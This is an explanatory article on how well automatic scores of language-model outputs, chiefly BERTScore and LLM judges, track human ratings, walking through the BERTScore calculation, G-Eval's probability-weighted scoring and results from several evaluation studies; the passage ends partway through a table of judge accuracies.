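# BERTScore, LLM judges and human ratings: how well automatic scores of language-model outputs track human judgement

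## Human ratings and the automatic scores meant to replace them

Automatic evaluation of generated text uses a program instead of a human reader to score what a language model writes. Researchers and developers use these scores to compare models, check whether a change has improved a system, and grade safety tests. Because the scores replace human judgement, their users usually justify them by showing that they correlate with the ratings people give the same outputs. Two kinds of scorer are in common use. BERTScore measures how similar an output is to a reference text, usually written by a person, that counts as a good answer. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare outputs against stated criteria.

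BERTScore and an LLM judge can disagree sharply about the same answer. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, put questions from Greek school and university entrance examinations to four language models. In one question, Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. Orpheus gives some to Hypatia, which doubles her number and leaves him with three more than she has. How many did each have at first? The reference answer is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 15 and 12. Kyriazi and colleagues call this completely incorrect, which would presumably mean a human rating of 1 on a 1-to-5 scale of correctness. The answer received a BERTScore of 0.71, but an LLM judge (Google's Gemma-3-27B) gave it 0.0 out of 1.

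Fifteen and twelve are the correct numbers after the gift, and the reference solution mentions both, which helps to explain the high BERTScore similarity. BERTScore compares two texts without using the question, so the words "at first" cannot affect it. The judge gave the mark that Kyriazi and colleagues wanted, but it wrongly stated in its explanation that 15 and 12 satisfy none of the conditions in the problem, when they add up to 27 and differ by three. A human marker who noticed this might have given some credit, because the rubric (the written criteria and score definitions given to a rater or judge) allowed 0.5 for an answer that finds part of the solution.

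The two scores also rank whole models differently. On the open questions from the university entrance examinations, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.7% by BERTScore, slightly ahead of the much larger Qwen3-32B at 63.9%. The judge gave Llama 30.8% and Qwen 75.5%. On closed questions, which a program marks against an answer key, Llama scored 49.5% and Qwen 66.1%, which indirectly supports the judge's ordering. Kyriazi and colleagues report no human marks for the open answers, so we can't tell how closely either score follows a human examiner.

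### How people rate outputs

According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020), the ideal way to show that one system writes better than another is to have several people score many of its outputs. The scores can be absolute or relative. Raters may give each output a number, often from 1 to 5, use a yes/no label to mark whether it has some property, such as containing a false statement, or pick the better of two outputs. A pairwise preference ranks two outputs but doesn't show whether both were bad, a yes/no label doesn't show degree, and a numerical scale depends on raters having roughly the same idea of what separates a 3 from a 4.

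Study designers therefore tend to collect several ratings per output and average them. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had human markers grade language models' answers to 50 statistics questions from 0 to 5. The final answer counted for 40% of the mark, the step-by-step explanation for 35% and the interpretation for 25%. The markers agreed fairly well about correctness but less well about explanation and interpretation, and they disagreed markedly about some models' answers. Nagarkar and colleagues kept all the marks and used the mean. Averaging reduces the effect of individual markers' quirks, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the markers share.

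Human ratings serve as the yardstick because whether a summary is clear or an explanation helpful depends on the people who read it, and no instrument measures this independently of readers. An answer key is enough only for tasks such as sums. But human evaluation is expensive, since it needs skilled raters and detailed guidelines. It is also slow, and Sai and colleagues point out that a team would make very little progress if it waited days for ratings after every small change to a model.

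### SummEval, a rated dataset

Much of the research on automatic scores relies on one collection of ratings. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and the summaries that 16 models had produced for them. Three experts, all of whom had written on summarisation, and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects. (The published table of ratings lists 17 systems, and later users such as *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) count 1,700 summaries from 17 models.)

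The table below defines the four aspects and gives the average ratings for two summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One summary wrongly says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The other is factually correct but repetitive, ending a sentence with "camera camera camera".

| Aspect | What the rater judges | False claim: experts / crowd | Repetition: experts / crowd |
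|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the sentences build into an organised whole | 2.7 / 3.2 | 3.3 / 3.0 |
| Consistency | Whether the article supports every statement | 2.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.2 |
| Fluency | Whether individual sentences are grammatical and readable | 4.7 / 3.4 | 1.7 / 2.8 |
| Relevance | Whether the summary keeps to the important content | 3.7 / 4.0 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The experts assigned each fault to the right aspect. The crowd workers gave middling scores to nearly everything, and across the dataset their average ratings barely correlated with the experts'. An automatic scorer that matches human ratings of these summaries could therefore match only one group's.

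Agreement among raters does not guarantee quality either. Fabbri and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the first round, the crowd workers reached 0.49 and the experts only 0.41. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, which raised their alpha to 0.71. They could see one another's scores during this review, so some of the gain may reflect raters moving towards their colleagues' scores, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. Fabbri and colleagues still used the expert ratings to test automatic metrics, and the examples above support that choice.

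### From word overlap to LLM judges

The oldest automatic scores count the words that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, both count matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It credits each n-gram in the reference only once, combines the results for several lengths (typically one to four words), and penalises very short outputs. The common ROUGE variants are based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output.

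*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the weakness of this approach with the reference "people like foreign cars". The output "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing but shares only one word in four with it. "People like visiting places abroad" means something else but scores higher, because it shares two words in five and the pair "people like". Overlap can also be very high when the meaning is wrong. In an example from Sai and colleagues, thirteen of a translation's fourteen words match the reference, but the translation calls the grapefruit "my most expensive fruit" instead of "my most loved fruit".

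BERTScore belongs to a second family, which measures degrees of similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An encoder such as BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, then turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The embeddings are contextual, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and a different one beside "loan". BERTScore pairs each token of the output with the most similar token in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and averages the similarities. This lets "imported" count as a partial match for "foreign".

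A third family of metrics is trained on human ratings. RUSE (2018) feeds sentence embeddings into a model trained to predict human ratings of translations. Zhang and colleagues object that such metrics need expensive ratings as training data and may transfer poorly to new material. The SummEval results give some support to the second objection. S³, a metric trained on ratings from older summarisation contests, matched the experts' ratings less closely on all four aspects than ROUGE-1, which simply counts shared single words.

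LLM judges, the most recent family, need no special training, although some developers train models for the purpose. The user writes the criteria into a prompt and the model returns a score. G-Eval, which used GPT-4, is a well-known early example from 2023. Nagarkar and colleagues prompted their judges to act as a professor of statistics and supplied the question, a correct solution and the answer to be graded. The judges marked the same three aspects as the human markers, from 0 to 5, with a written description for each band of marks.

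Unlike LLM judges, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore always need a reference, and a poor one makes their scores less reliable. In SummEval, experts rated the dataset's own reference summaries at 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while summaries by BART, one of the better models, got 4.18 and 4.25. Many of the references were bullet points strung together, some with leftover links to other articles, so similarity to them is weak evidence of quality. An LLM judge can avoid this problem by working from the article or question alone, but it must then work out the correct answer itself. The judges in the Greek and statistics studies were given the reference, so avoiding a bad reference does not explain the cases where they did better than BERTScore.

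### Testing a scorer against people

Meta-evaluation tests a scorer by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. The result is usually a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how strongly outputs with higher human ratings tend to get higher automatic scores, with 0 meaning no such tendency. The three common coefficients are Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau.

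Researchers prefer correlation to comparing scores directly, partly because the scales differ. A BERTScore of 0.71 does not mean that an answer is 71% right. BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow range, though this alone does not stop them from ranking outputs correctly. In the candy problem, however, the ranking itself was poor, because the wrong answer scored as high as a typical answer from a strong model. Qwen3-32B's answers to mathematics questions from the same set of school examinations averaged a BERTScore of 0.71 and a judge's score of 0.89.

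*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) contains a typical meta-evaluation, done to justify an LLM judge that the researchers needed for another purpose. People scored the first 100 outputs from one task using the judge's rubric, and their scores correlated with the judge's at a Pearson's r of 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency. The researchers concluded from the very small p-values that the judge was reliable. The correlations are high, but the p-values add little, since they only make it implausible that the true correlation is zero. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) warns that a judge can give the same output the same score every time and still differ from people, and recommends testing both consistency and agreement with people.

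Researchers who run such tests usually report that BERTScore tracks human ratings weakly and that capable LLM judges track them better. In 2019, however, Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore correlated highly with human judgements of translations and image captions, and better than the metrics then in use. It did less well on summaries. When Fabbri and colleagues ranked summarisation systems by BERTScore and by expert rating, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.21 for coherence, 0.04 for consistency, 0.24 for fluency and 0.43 for relevance. ROUGE-1 did better on the first three and about as well on relevance.

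In a more recent comparison, using the statistics answers, Nagarkar and colleagues found a tau of 0.02 between BERTScore and the overall human mark, against 0.30, 0.48 and 0.54 for three LLM judges. All three judges were small models by the standards of 2026, which makes the gap more impressive. The judges also made serious mistakes. One gave 3.5 out of 5 on every aspect to an answer that used an unsuitable method and put a gambler's chance of winning at about 0.05 instead of 0.25. On the correctness of one model's answers, the same judge had a tau of -0.05, compared with 0.34 for BERTScore.

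It seems safest to test the usual finding for each task and each judge. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed the literature and found that LLM judges often correlate better with human judgement than older metrics do, but that the correlations vary a good deal between tasks and datasets. Some studies point the other way, though they tend to be small. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, BERTScore had a Pearson's r of 0.59 with human grades, on only 15 model-written solutions. The LLM judge gave all 15 the same score on at least one aspect, so its correlation with the human grades could not be computed there. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge's scores were only modestly related to human ratings from 1 to 5. The comparison used the average scores of just five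 models, so even the strongest coefficient reported for the judge's coherence score, 0.67, was not statistically significant.

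## How BERTScore computes a score and what it cannot detect

BERTScore compares an output with a reference and returns recall, precision, and F1, which combines the other two. A single quoted BERTScore is usually the F1. After the encoder produces its vectors, the remaining arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so readers can trace most of the metric's mistakes to a particular step.

### The calculation

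The encoder processes the two texts separately and produces a contextual vector for every token at each of its many layers. Vectors from the middle layers tend to work best for comparing meaning. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders and chose a layer for each by testing on translations from a 2016 competition. For English they recommend RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, and for most other languages a multilingual version of BERT.

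The program then compares every reference token with every output token by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. For each reference token, the program finds the most similar output token and keeps that similarity. This matching is called "greedy" because each token gets its best match regardless of the others, so two reference tokens can match the same output token. Recall is the average of the similarities kept for the reference tokens. The same procedure starting from the output tokens gives precision.

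Suppose the reference has m tokens, the output has n, and s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between reference token i and output token j. Then:

R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ s(i, j)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall falls when the reference contains something with no close counterpart in the output, and precision falls when the output contains something with no close counterpart in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is closer to the lower one. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 because it performed reliably across their translation tests, while recall or precision alone was sometimes better and sometimes worse.

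The plain averages count "the" as heavily as "grapefruit". An optional weighting, inverse document frequency (idf), gives more influence to rare words. If d of the M references in a test set contain the token w, then:

idf(w) = -log(d/M)

With natural logarithms, a word found in 500 of 1,000 references gets a weight of 0.7, and a word in only 10 of them gets 4.6. The program multiplies each token's best similarity by the token's weight, then divides the sum by the total weight. In Zhang and colleagues' translation tests, this weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't help. On image captions, it raised the correlation between recall and human judgement from 0.89 to 0.92, perhaps because people who judge captions care mostly about content words.

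Another option makes the scores easier to read. In theory a BERTScore can lie anywhere between -1 and 1, but in practice even unrelated texts score well above 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired a million random sentences from a large collection of web text with other random sentences and averaged the scores. They call the average the baseline, b, and rescale each score with it. For recall:

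rescaled R = (R - b) / (1 - b)

The same formula rescales precision and F1. Unrelated texts now score about 0 and identical texts still score 1. The formula subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another, positive constant. This preserves the ranking of outputs and any linear relationship with human ratings, so neither Pearson's r nor Spearman's rho changes. This holds only if all the scores share one baseline. Each language and encoder has its own baseline b, so pooling rescaled scores from several languages may give a different correlation from pooling the raw scores.

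### A reversed meaning and a correct paraphrase

The following example is invented, including all the similarity scores. The reference is "the drug is safe". One output, "the drug is not safe", reverses the meaning, and another, "this medicine causes no harm", preserves it.

| Best match for | "the drug is not safe" | "this medicine causes no harm" |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| "drug" | 0.96 | 0.90 |
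| "is" | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| "safe" | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| The output's extra word ("not" or "no") | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

For the first output, recall is the average similarity of the four reference tokens, (0.97 + 0.96 + 0.94 + 0.93) / 4 = 0.95. Precision includes the same four similarities plus 0.60 for "not", which makes 4.40 / 5 = 0.88, and F1 is 0.91. The paraphrase matches less closely at every word and scores 0.80. BERTScore therefore ranks the output that contradicts the reference above the paraphrase.

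Rescaling makes the gap look larger without correcting it. With a baseline of 0.70, the false statement would score 0.70 and the paraphrase 0.33.

The word "not" lowers the score only slightly because BERTScore averages over all the tokens. A poorly matched token lowers the average by its shortfall divided by the number of tokens. Here the shortfall is 0.35 (0.95 minus 0.60) and the output has five tokens, so precision falls by 0.07. In a 200-token answer, the same word would lower precision by less than 0.002. The encoder also adjusts the vectors of neighbouring words, which is why "safe" matches "safe" at 0.93 rather than 1.00, but such adjustments are usually small.

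A transcript can lose a negation and still get a very high BERTScore. *SITAR* (2026), which proposes a new metric for speech transcripts, includes four sentences that have each lost one "not", an error of one word in nineteen. BERTScore's F1 for these transcripts ranged from 0.951 to 0.987. In one pair, about a meeting, the first error reversed whether the speaker was free for lunch and the second reversed whether the speaker would attend. The second error was more serious but scored slightly higher, 0.953 against 0.951. In the other pair, about a flight booking, the more serious error scored lower. Four sentences are too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

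Giving more weight to rare words is unlikely to solve this problem. "Not" is common in most text collections, so its idf weight is low, and the weighting may even reduce the effect of a negation.

### Wrong numbers and scrambled words

A wrong fact often differs from the right one by a single token, and BERTScore may still find a close match for that token. *FinNuE* (2025), a study of BERTScore on financial text, compares statements that revenue increased by 3.56%, by 4% and by 40%. The 4% figure could be a rounding of 3.56%, but 40% is far higher growth. The encoder's tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", none of which carries the value of the whole number. According to *FinNuE*, the matching step pairs "4" with "40" at a high similarity because they share a digit.

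The context probably contributes too, because encoders give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, and both numbers appear between "by" and a percentage sign. Opposites such as "rose" and "fell" also get similar vectors, since they fit into the same sentences.

Word order affects the score only through the encoder, because the matching step ignores position. A token at the start of the reference can pair with one at the end of the output. Zhang and colleagues expected contextual vectors to carry enough information about order to make up for this, and tested the idea on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but are not paraphrases, so a good metric should score the pair lower than a true paraphrase.

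The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect metric gives 1. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.685, or 0.693 with idf weighting, the best result among metrics that needed no training on paraphrases. Metrics based on overlapping words or characters or on edit distance ranged from 0.527 for BLEU to 0.650. A version of BERT trained on paraphrase pairs reached 0.831.

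Zhang and colleagues describe BERTScore's drop on this test, from 0.761 on ordinary pairs of questions, as slight, but it seems larger than that. Guessing would score 0.5, so the metric lost well over a quarter of its advantage over guessing, and it scored a false paraphrase above a true one in about three comparisons out of ten. Training doesn't always help. BERT trained only on the ordinary question pairs scored 0.963 on them but 0.351 on the scrambled ones, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

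BERTScore can also stay high when an output reverses cause and effect. In an example from *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people writing together with language models, an improvement "enables the model to scale to larger capacities" in the reference, but "is caused by the increase in model capacity" in the output. *MindCopilot* reports a high BERTScore for this pair, without giving the figure, and attributes it to what both sentences mention.

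### Good answers that differ from the reference

The correct paraphrase in the drug example lost points. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) still rates BERTScore as more robust to paraphrase than BLEU or ROUGE, which measure word overlap. The survey also notes that BERTScore depends on its encoder. An encoder that has seen little legal or medical text may not represent two technical terms as similar even when they mean the same thing.

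Using several references can reduce the problem. For image captions, Zhang and colleagues had about five human captions per picture, scored each output against all of them and kept the highest score. This works when acceptable answers resemble one another. A request for a bedtime story or advice on a difficult conversation has too many good answers for five references to cover, so an excellent answer may resemble none of them.

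BERTScore ignores the prompt and any source document. A summary can include a true and important fact from the article and lose precision because the reference summary left it out. An answer can resemble the reference closely and still ignore an instruction in the prompt, such as a length limit. hamel.dev's *Q* (2025), a practitioner's answer to a question about similarity metrics, gives the example of an assistant for estate agents that suggests property viewings at times that aren't available. The message may be worded just like a good one, and only a check against the calendar would reveal the mistake. The article concludes that BERTScore and similar metrics are not useful for most applications of language models, though it accepts that similarity measures can be useful in search. The example describes a real gap, but the article offers no data, and its conclusion is broader than the example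 can support.

### Length

Adding tokens to an output tends to raise recall or leave it unchanged, because each new token gives the reference tokens another possible match. It lowers precision if the new tokens have no counterpart in the reference, even when they are correct and helpful. A very short output can have high precision but low recall, because a few well-chosen words can match the reference while leaving most of it unmatched.

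The choice between recall, precision and F1 can strongly affect how well BERTScore tracks human judgement. Zhang and colleagues compared twelve captioning systems, correlating each version of the score with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.89 for recall, -0.11 for precision and 0.32 for F1, the version usually used. This is weak evidence that recall is always best for captions, because the comparison included only twelve systems and the version was chosen after the results were known.

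Some researchers deliberately match tokens in only one direction. *CiteFix* (2025), a method for correcting citations in generated answers, compares a single claim with a whole retrieved document and averages over the claim's tokens alone, so other material in the document doesn't lower the score. But a long document contains so many tokens that most of the words in an unsupported claim will probably have a good match somewhere in it.

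BERTScore doesn't respond reliably to missing text either. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added artificial errors to texts and checked whether each metric's score fell accordingly. They found that BERTScore did not reliably penalize truncated summaries. One likely reason is that the remaining words still match the reference, so precision stays high and partly offsets the drop in recall.

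*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, more recent comparison of how scores vary with length. Its benchmark, Omni-StoryBench, is built from 900 pairs of consecutive pages in children's books. The system receives the first page and a description of what should happen next, then produces the next page's narration, picture and speech. BERTScore compares the narration with the real next page, and three LLM judges rate it from 1 to 10 on criteria such as continuity and agreement with the description. Across about 28,000 narrations, longer ones tended to have lower BERTScores (a correlation of -0.39) and slightly higher scores from the judges (0.10).

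It isn't clear whether BERTScore or the LLM judges were right. The real pages average 107 characters, while the strongest models wrote more than 200. Hyeon and colleagues regard the extra detail as a failure of style that the judges overlooked, and a parent reading aloud to a small child might agree. However, when they asked 24 people to rate outputs for ten of the page pairs with the judges' rubric, the people ranked the systems' narration much as the judges had (Spearman's rho of 0.86). That rubric has no criterion for brevity, so neither group had much reason to mark down long narration. BERTScore's preference for short text was arguably useful here, but only because the references were short and a good children's page should be too.

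BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens at a time, usually fewer than 400 English words, and the standard BERTScore software discards the rest. Two reports with the same first page will therefore get the same score, even if their conclusions differ. *CiteFix* uses Longformer, an encoder that accepts longer texts, but the score is still an average, so a single false sentence affects it even less in ten pages than in one.

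### Why the scores crowd together

BERTScores usually fall in a narrow part of the available scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the way encoders arrange their vectors, which may leave even unrelated words fairly similar. The matching step adds to the effect because it counts only each token's highest similarity, and common words and punctuation have close matches in almost any text.

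In Kyriazi and colleagues' study of Greek examinations, four models' average BERTScores on two benchmarks all fell between 64% and 71%, while the LLM judge's averages for the same answers ranged from 31% to 84%. The wrong answer to the candy problem scored 0.71, which is within the BERTScore range.

A BERTScore of 66% and a judge's mark of 31% are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure an error. Kyriazi and colleagues therefore read too much into the absolute scores when they conclude that BERTScore over-reports the performance of the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and under-reports that of the much stronger Gemma-4-26B. The order of the models is better evidence, but the two benchmarks give conflicting results on it.

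| Model | School exams: BERTScore / judge | University entrance exams: BERTScore / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 / 84.2 | 63.9 / 75.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.4 / 83.5 | 66.9 / 74.0 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.3 / 69.9 | 64.8 / 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 / 45.5 | 65.7 / 30.8 |

On the school examinations, BERTScore ranked the four models in the same order as the judge, although its scores spanned only four points. Pearson's r between the two sets of scores is 0.87. On the university entrance examinations, the range of BERTScore values was about as narrow, but the model the judge ranked first came last, and r is -0.14. Four models are too few for either coefficient to mean much, and the judge is only a substitute for a human examiner. The contrast still illustrates that a narrow range does not by itself lower a correlation. Rescaling could spread either set of BERTScore values across the whole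 scale without changing r.

A correlation weakens when differences unrelated to quality account for much of the variation inside the band. On the university entrance examinations, Qwen had the lowest average BERTScore, 1.8 points behind Llama. Without the Latin questions, it would still have come last, but only about 0.4 points behind Llama. On the Latin questions, Qwen averaged 53 and Llama 62, although the judge gave Qwen twice Llama's mark. Kyriazi and colleagues don't explain Qwen's low score, which might come from the wording or length of its answers or from the encoder's handling of Latin.

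Omni-StoryBench shows the same pattern with more systems. Hyeon and colleagues tested 32 combinations of 13 text-writing models with various image and speech generators. On a scale of 0 to 10, average BERTScores ranged from 8.02 to 9.08, while the judges' average scores for the narration ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. They did not rescale BERTScore with the baseline, which partly explains the narrow range of BERTScores. Even so, the two sets of scores correlated moderately across systems, with a Pearson's r of 0.54 and a Spearman's rho of 0.70.

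The agreement was much weaker among systems with similar BERTScores. Five of the text-writing models had average BERTScores between 8.71 and 8.73, but the judges' averages for them ranged from 4.1 to 7.6. Dynin-Omni had the highest BERTScore, 9.08, but only 6.2 from the judges, while GPT-5.4 had a BERTScore of 8.82 and 9.4 from the judges. A developer using BERTScore could safely have rejected AnyGPT, which came last by both measures, but would have learned very little about which of the others to choose.

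The narrow range of BERTScore values also reduces the metric's influence when developers average it with other measures. The main Omni-StoryBench score is the plain average of seven components, including BERTScore. Because BERTScore differed so little between systems, it accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in the total, compared with 29% for the judges' scores of the same narration. When Hyeon and colleagues removed BERTScore from the average, no system moved more than two places in the ranking.

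## How an LLM judge produces a score and where it errs

An LLM judge writes a reply to a grading prompt, and a program converts the reply into a number. The score therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the rules for converting the reply. BERTScore, by contrast, applies the same formula to every pair of texts.

### One judgement, step by step

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that should score low for faithfulness, which means reflecting the input without adding unrelated information. A user pastes in an email announcing a meeting on Wednesday, January 2, and asks what the email is about. The output gives the date as January 3.

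Their prompt for judging faithfulness starts with the question the judge must decide and a short definition of an unfaithful answer. The user's request, including the email, comes next, followed by the output. The prompt ends with instructions to explain the reasoning and then choose one of five labels, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". Other prompts may describe each score at length or include a reference.

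The explanation comes before the label because a language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The explanation can therefore influence the label only if it comes first. The explanation may still be wrong when the label is right, as it was for the candy problem.

A program then finds the text after the word "Answer", matches it to one of the five labels and replaces the label with a number, perhaps 0.75 for "most is faithful". Scoring can fail if the model refuses to grade the text, returns a label that isn't on the list or receives a prompt that exceeds its input limit. Developers have to decide whether to retry, drop the item or count it as an error. Dropping items is risky when the failures cluster, for instance on sensitive topics.

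Judges could disagree even on this simple case. One could reasonably answer "most is faithful" because only one digit is wrong, and the prompt contains no worked examples to rule that out.

Judges can also compare outputs, either by picking the better of two (pairwise comparison) or by ranking several. The prompt can include a reference in any of these formats. If the reference is a single correct answer, such as the result of a calculation, the judge only has to check whether the output agrees with it, which is usually much easier than grading without a reference.

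### G-Eval

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later judges have copied in part. The user writes a short description of the task and a definition of one aspect, such as coherence. The model then generates a list of evaluation steps, which the program adds to the prompt for every output. For the coherence of a summary, the steps were to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. The second step goes beyond the definition of coherence, since SummEval's raters judged coverage of the important content under relevance. Generated steps can therefore mix aspects that the human raters scored separately.

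The prompt ends with a form that has a blank after the word "Coherence", and the model fills in a number without explanation. In Liu and colleagues' example, the article is about Paul Merson's row with the footballer Andros Townsend, who had come on as a substitute late in a match. The summary wrongly says that Merson came on, and it received 2.59 for coherence.

A score like 2.59 comes from a further calculation. Liu and colleagues had noticed that models nearly always return whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number, often 3, tends to dominate. Many outputs then receive the same score, so the judge can't rank them. G-Eval instead uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. If p(sᵢ) is the probability of score sᵢ, then:

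score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the model assigns a summary probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the scores 3, 4 and 5, its weighted score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. A second summary with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 3.7. A judge that returned only the most likely score would give both summaries a 4, but the weighted scores rank the first one higher.

OpenAI did not make GPT-4's token probabilities available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for each score 20 times with random sampling turned on. They used the share of replies that gave each number in place of its probability.

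On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman's rho of 0.514 with the human ratings, compared with 0.225 for BERTScore. These are within-prompt correlations, calculated among the summaries of each article and then averaged. G-Eval's coefficients were 0.582 for coherence, 0.507 for consistency, 0.506 for fluency and 0.547 for relevance. Their average is 0.536, and it is unclear why the published average is lower.

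The refinements contributed less than the choice of model. GPT-4's rho was 0.502 without the probability weighting and 0.500 without the generated steps, while GPT-3.5's was 0.401 with both. The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, raising its rho from 0.346 to 0.401.

By contrast, Kendall's tau for GPT-4 fell from 0.446 without the weighting to 0.418 with it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties and warn against treating the higher figure as better. Some versions of tau partly exclude tied pairs, so a judge that gives two summaries the same score may avoid a penalty for ranking them wrongly.

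### Why a judge can track human ratings

An LLM judge can use information that BERTScore never receives, such as the raters' criteria. SummEval's raters scored each summary on four aspects, but BERTScore gives the same score for all four. G-Eval scores each aspect using a definition close to the one the raters used. Spiliopoulou and colleagues gave people and LLM judges the same rubric.

The judge also has the user's request and any source document, so in the email example it can check the date in the output against the date in the email.

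A judge can also accept a good answer that nobody anticipated. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for ten restaurants with a Yelp rating of 5 in a town that has only seven. An answer that says so and lists the seven deserves a high mark for completeness, but it would look incomplete next to a reference containing ten names. But the judge needs the listings, or a way to search them, to know that seven is correct. Without either, it might give a confident false answer the same mark.

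### Why stronger models usually judge better, and where that stops

A stronger model is more likely to know the relevant facts and notice a mistake, and it tends to follow a long rubric more closely. On QAGS, a test of whether summaries contain unsupported claims, G-Eval's average rho was 0.611 with GPT-4 and 0.461 with GPT-3.5. But on ratings of chatbot replies, the two models were almost equal, at 0.588 and 0.585. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the task was relatively easy.

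Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared nine LLM judges with human raters on six aspects. Stronger judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally had a higher Spearman's rho with the human ratings. Rho was highest for the two aspects on which the human raters agreed most, completeness and helpfulness, where it exceeded 0.4. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was 0.47 for each of these aspects and between 0.14 and 0.31 for the other four: faithfulness, conciseness, logical correctness and logical robustness.

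A rho just above 0.4 is less low than it looks, because the human raters' scores did not correlate much more strongly with each other. A second, more experienced team rated 210 of the outputs, and its average ratings correlated with the first team's at 0.47 for completeness, 0.56 for helpfulness and only 0.12 for conciseness. A stronger judge could have done little better on conciseness, because nearly all the outputs received similar marks for it.

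Judging becomes much less reliable when the judge can't solve the problem itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare a wrong answer with a right one on questions the judges had got wrong. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better choice, and gave other models' wrong answers about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge did only moderately better than chance.

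The same limit appears in LongJudgeBench, the test presented in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The test's outputs average about 9,250 tokens, whereas most earlier tests used outputs of a few hundred. These long outputs include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and worked solutions. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge and human experts prefer the same output or, for worked solutions, the share of solutions the judge correctly labels right or wrong.

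The table gives accuracy in per cent. The averages leave out creative writing, for which there were no suitable references.

| Judge | Average: no help | Average: rubric | Average: reference | Worked solutions: no help | Worked solutions: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 53.2 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 59.8 | 89.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 82.3 |
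| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 53.5 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 49.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 47.4 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 45.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 70.9 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 41.7 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 79.8 |

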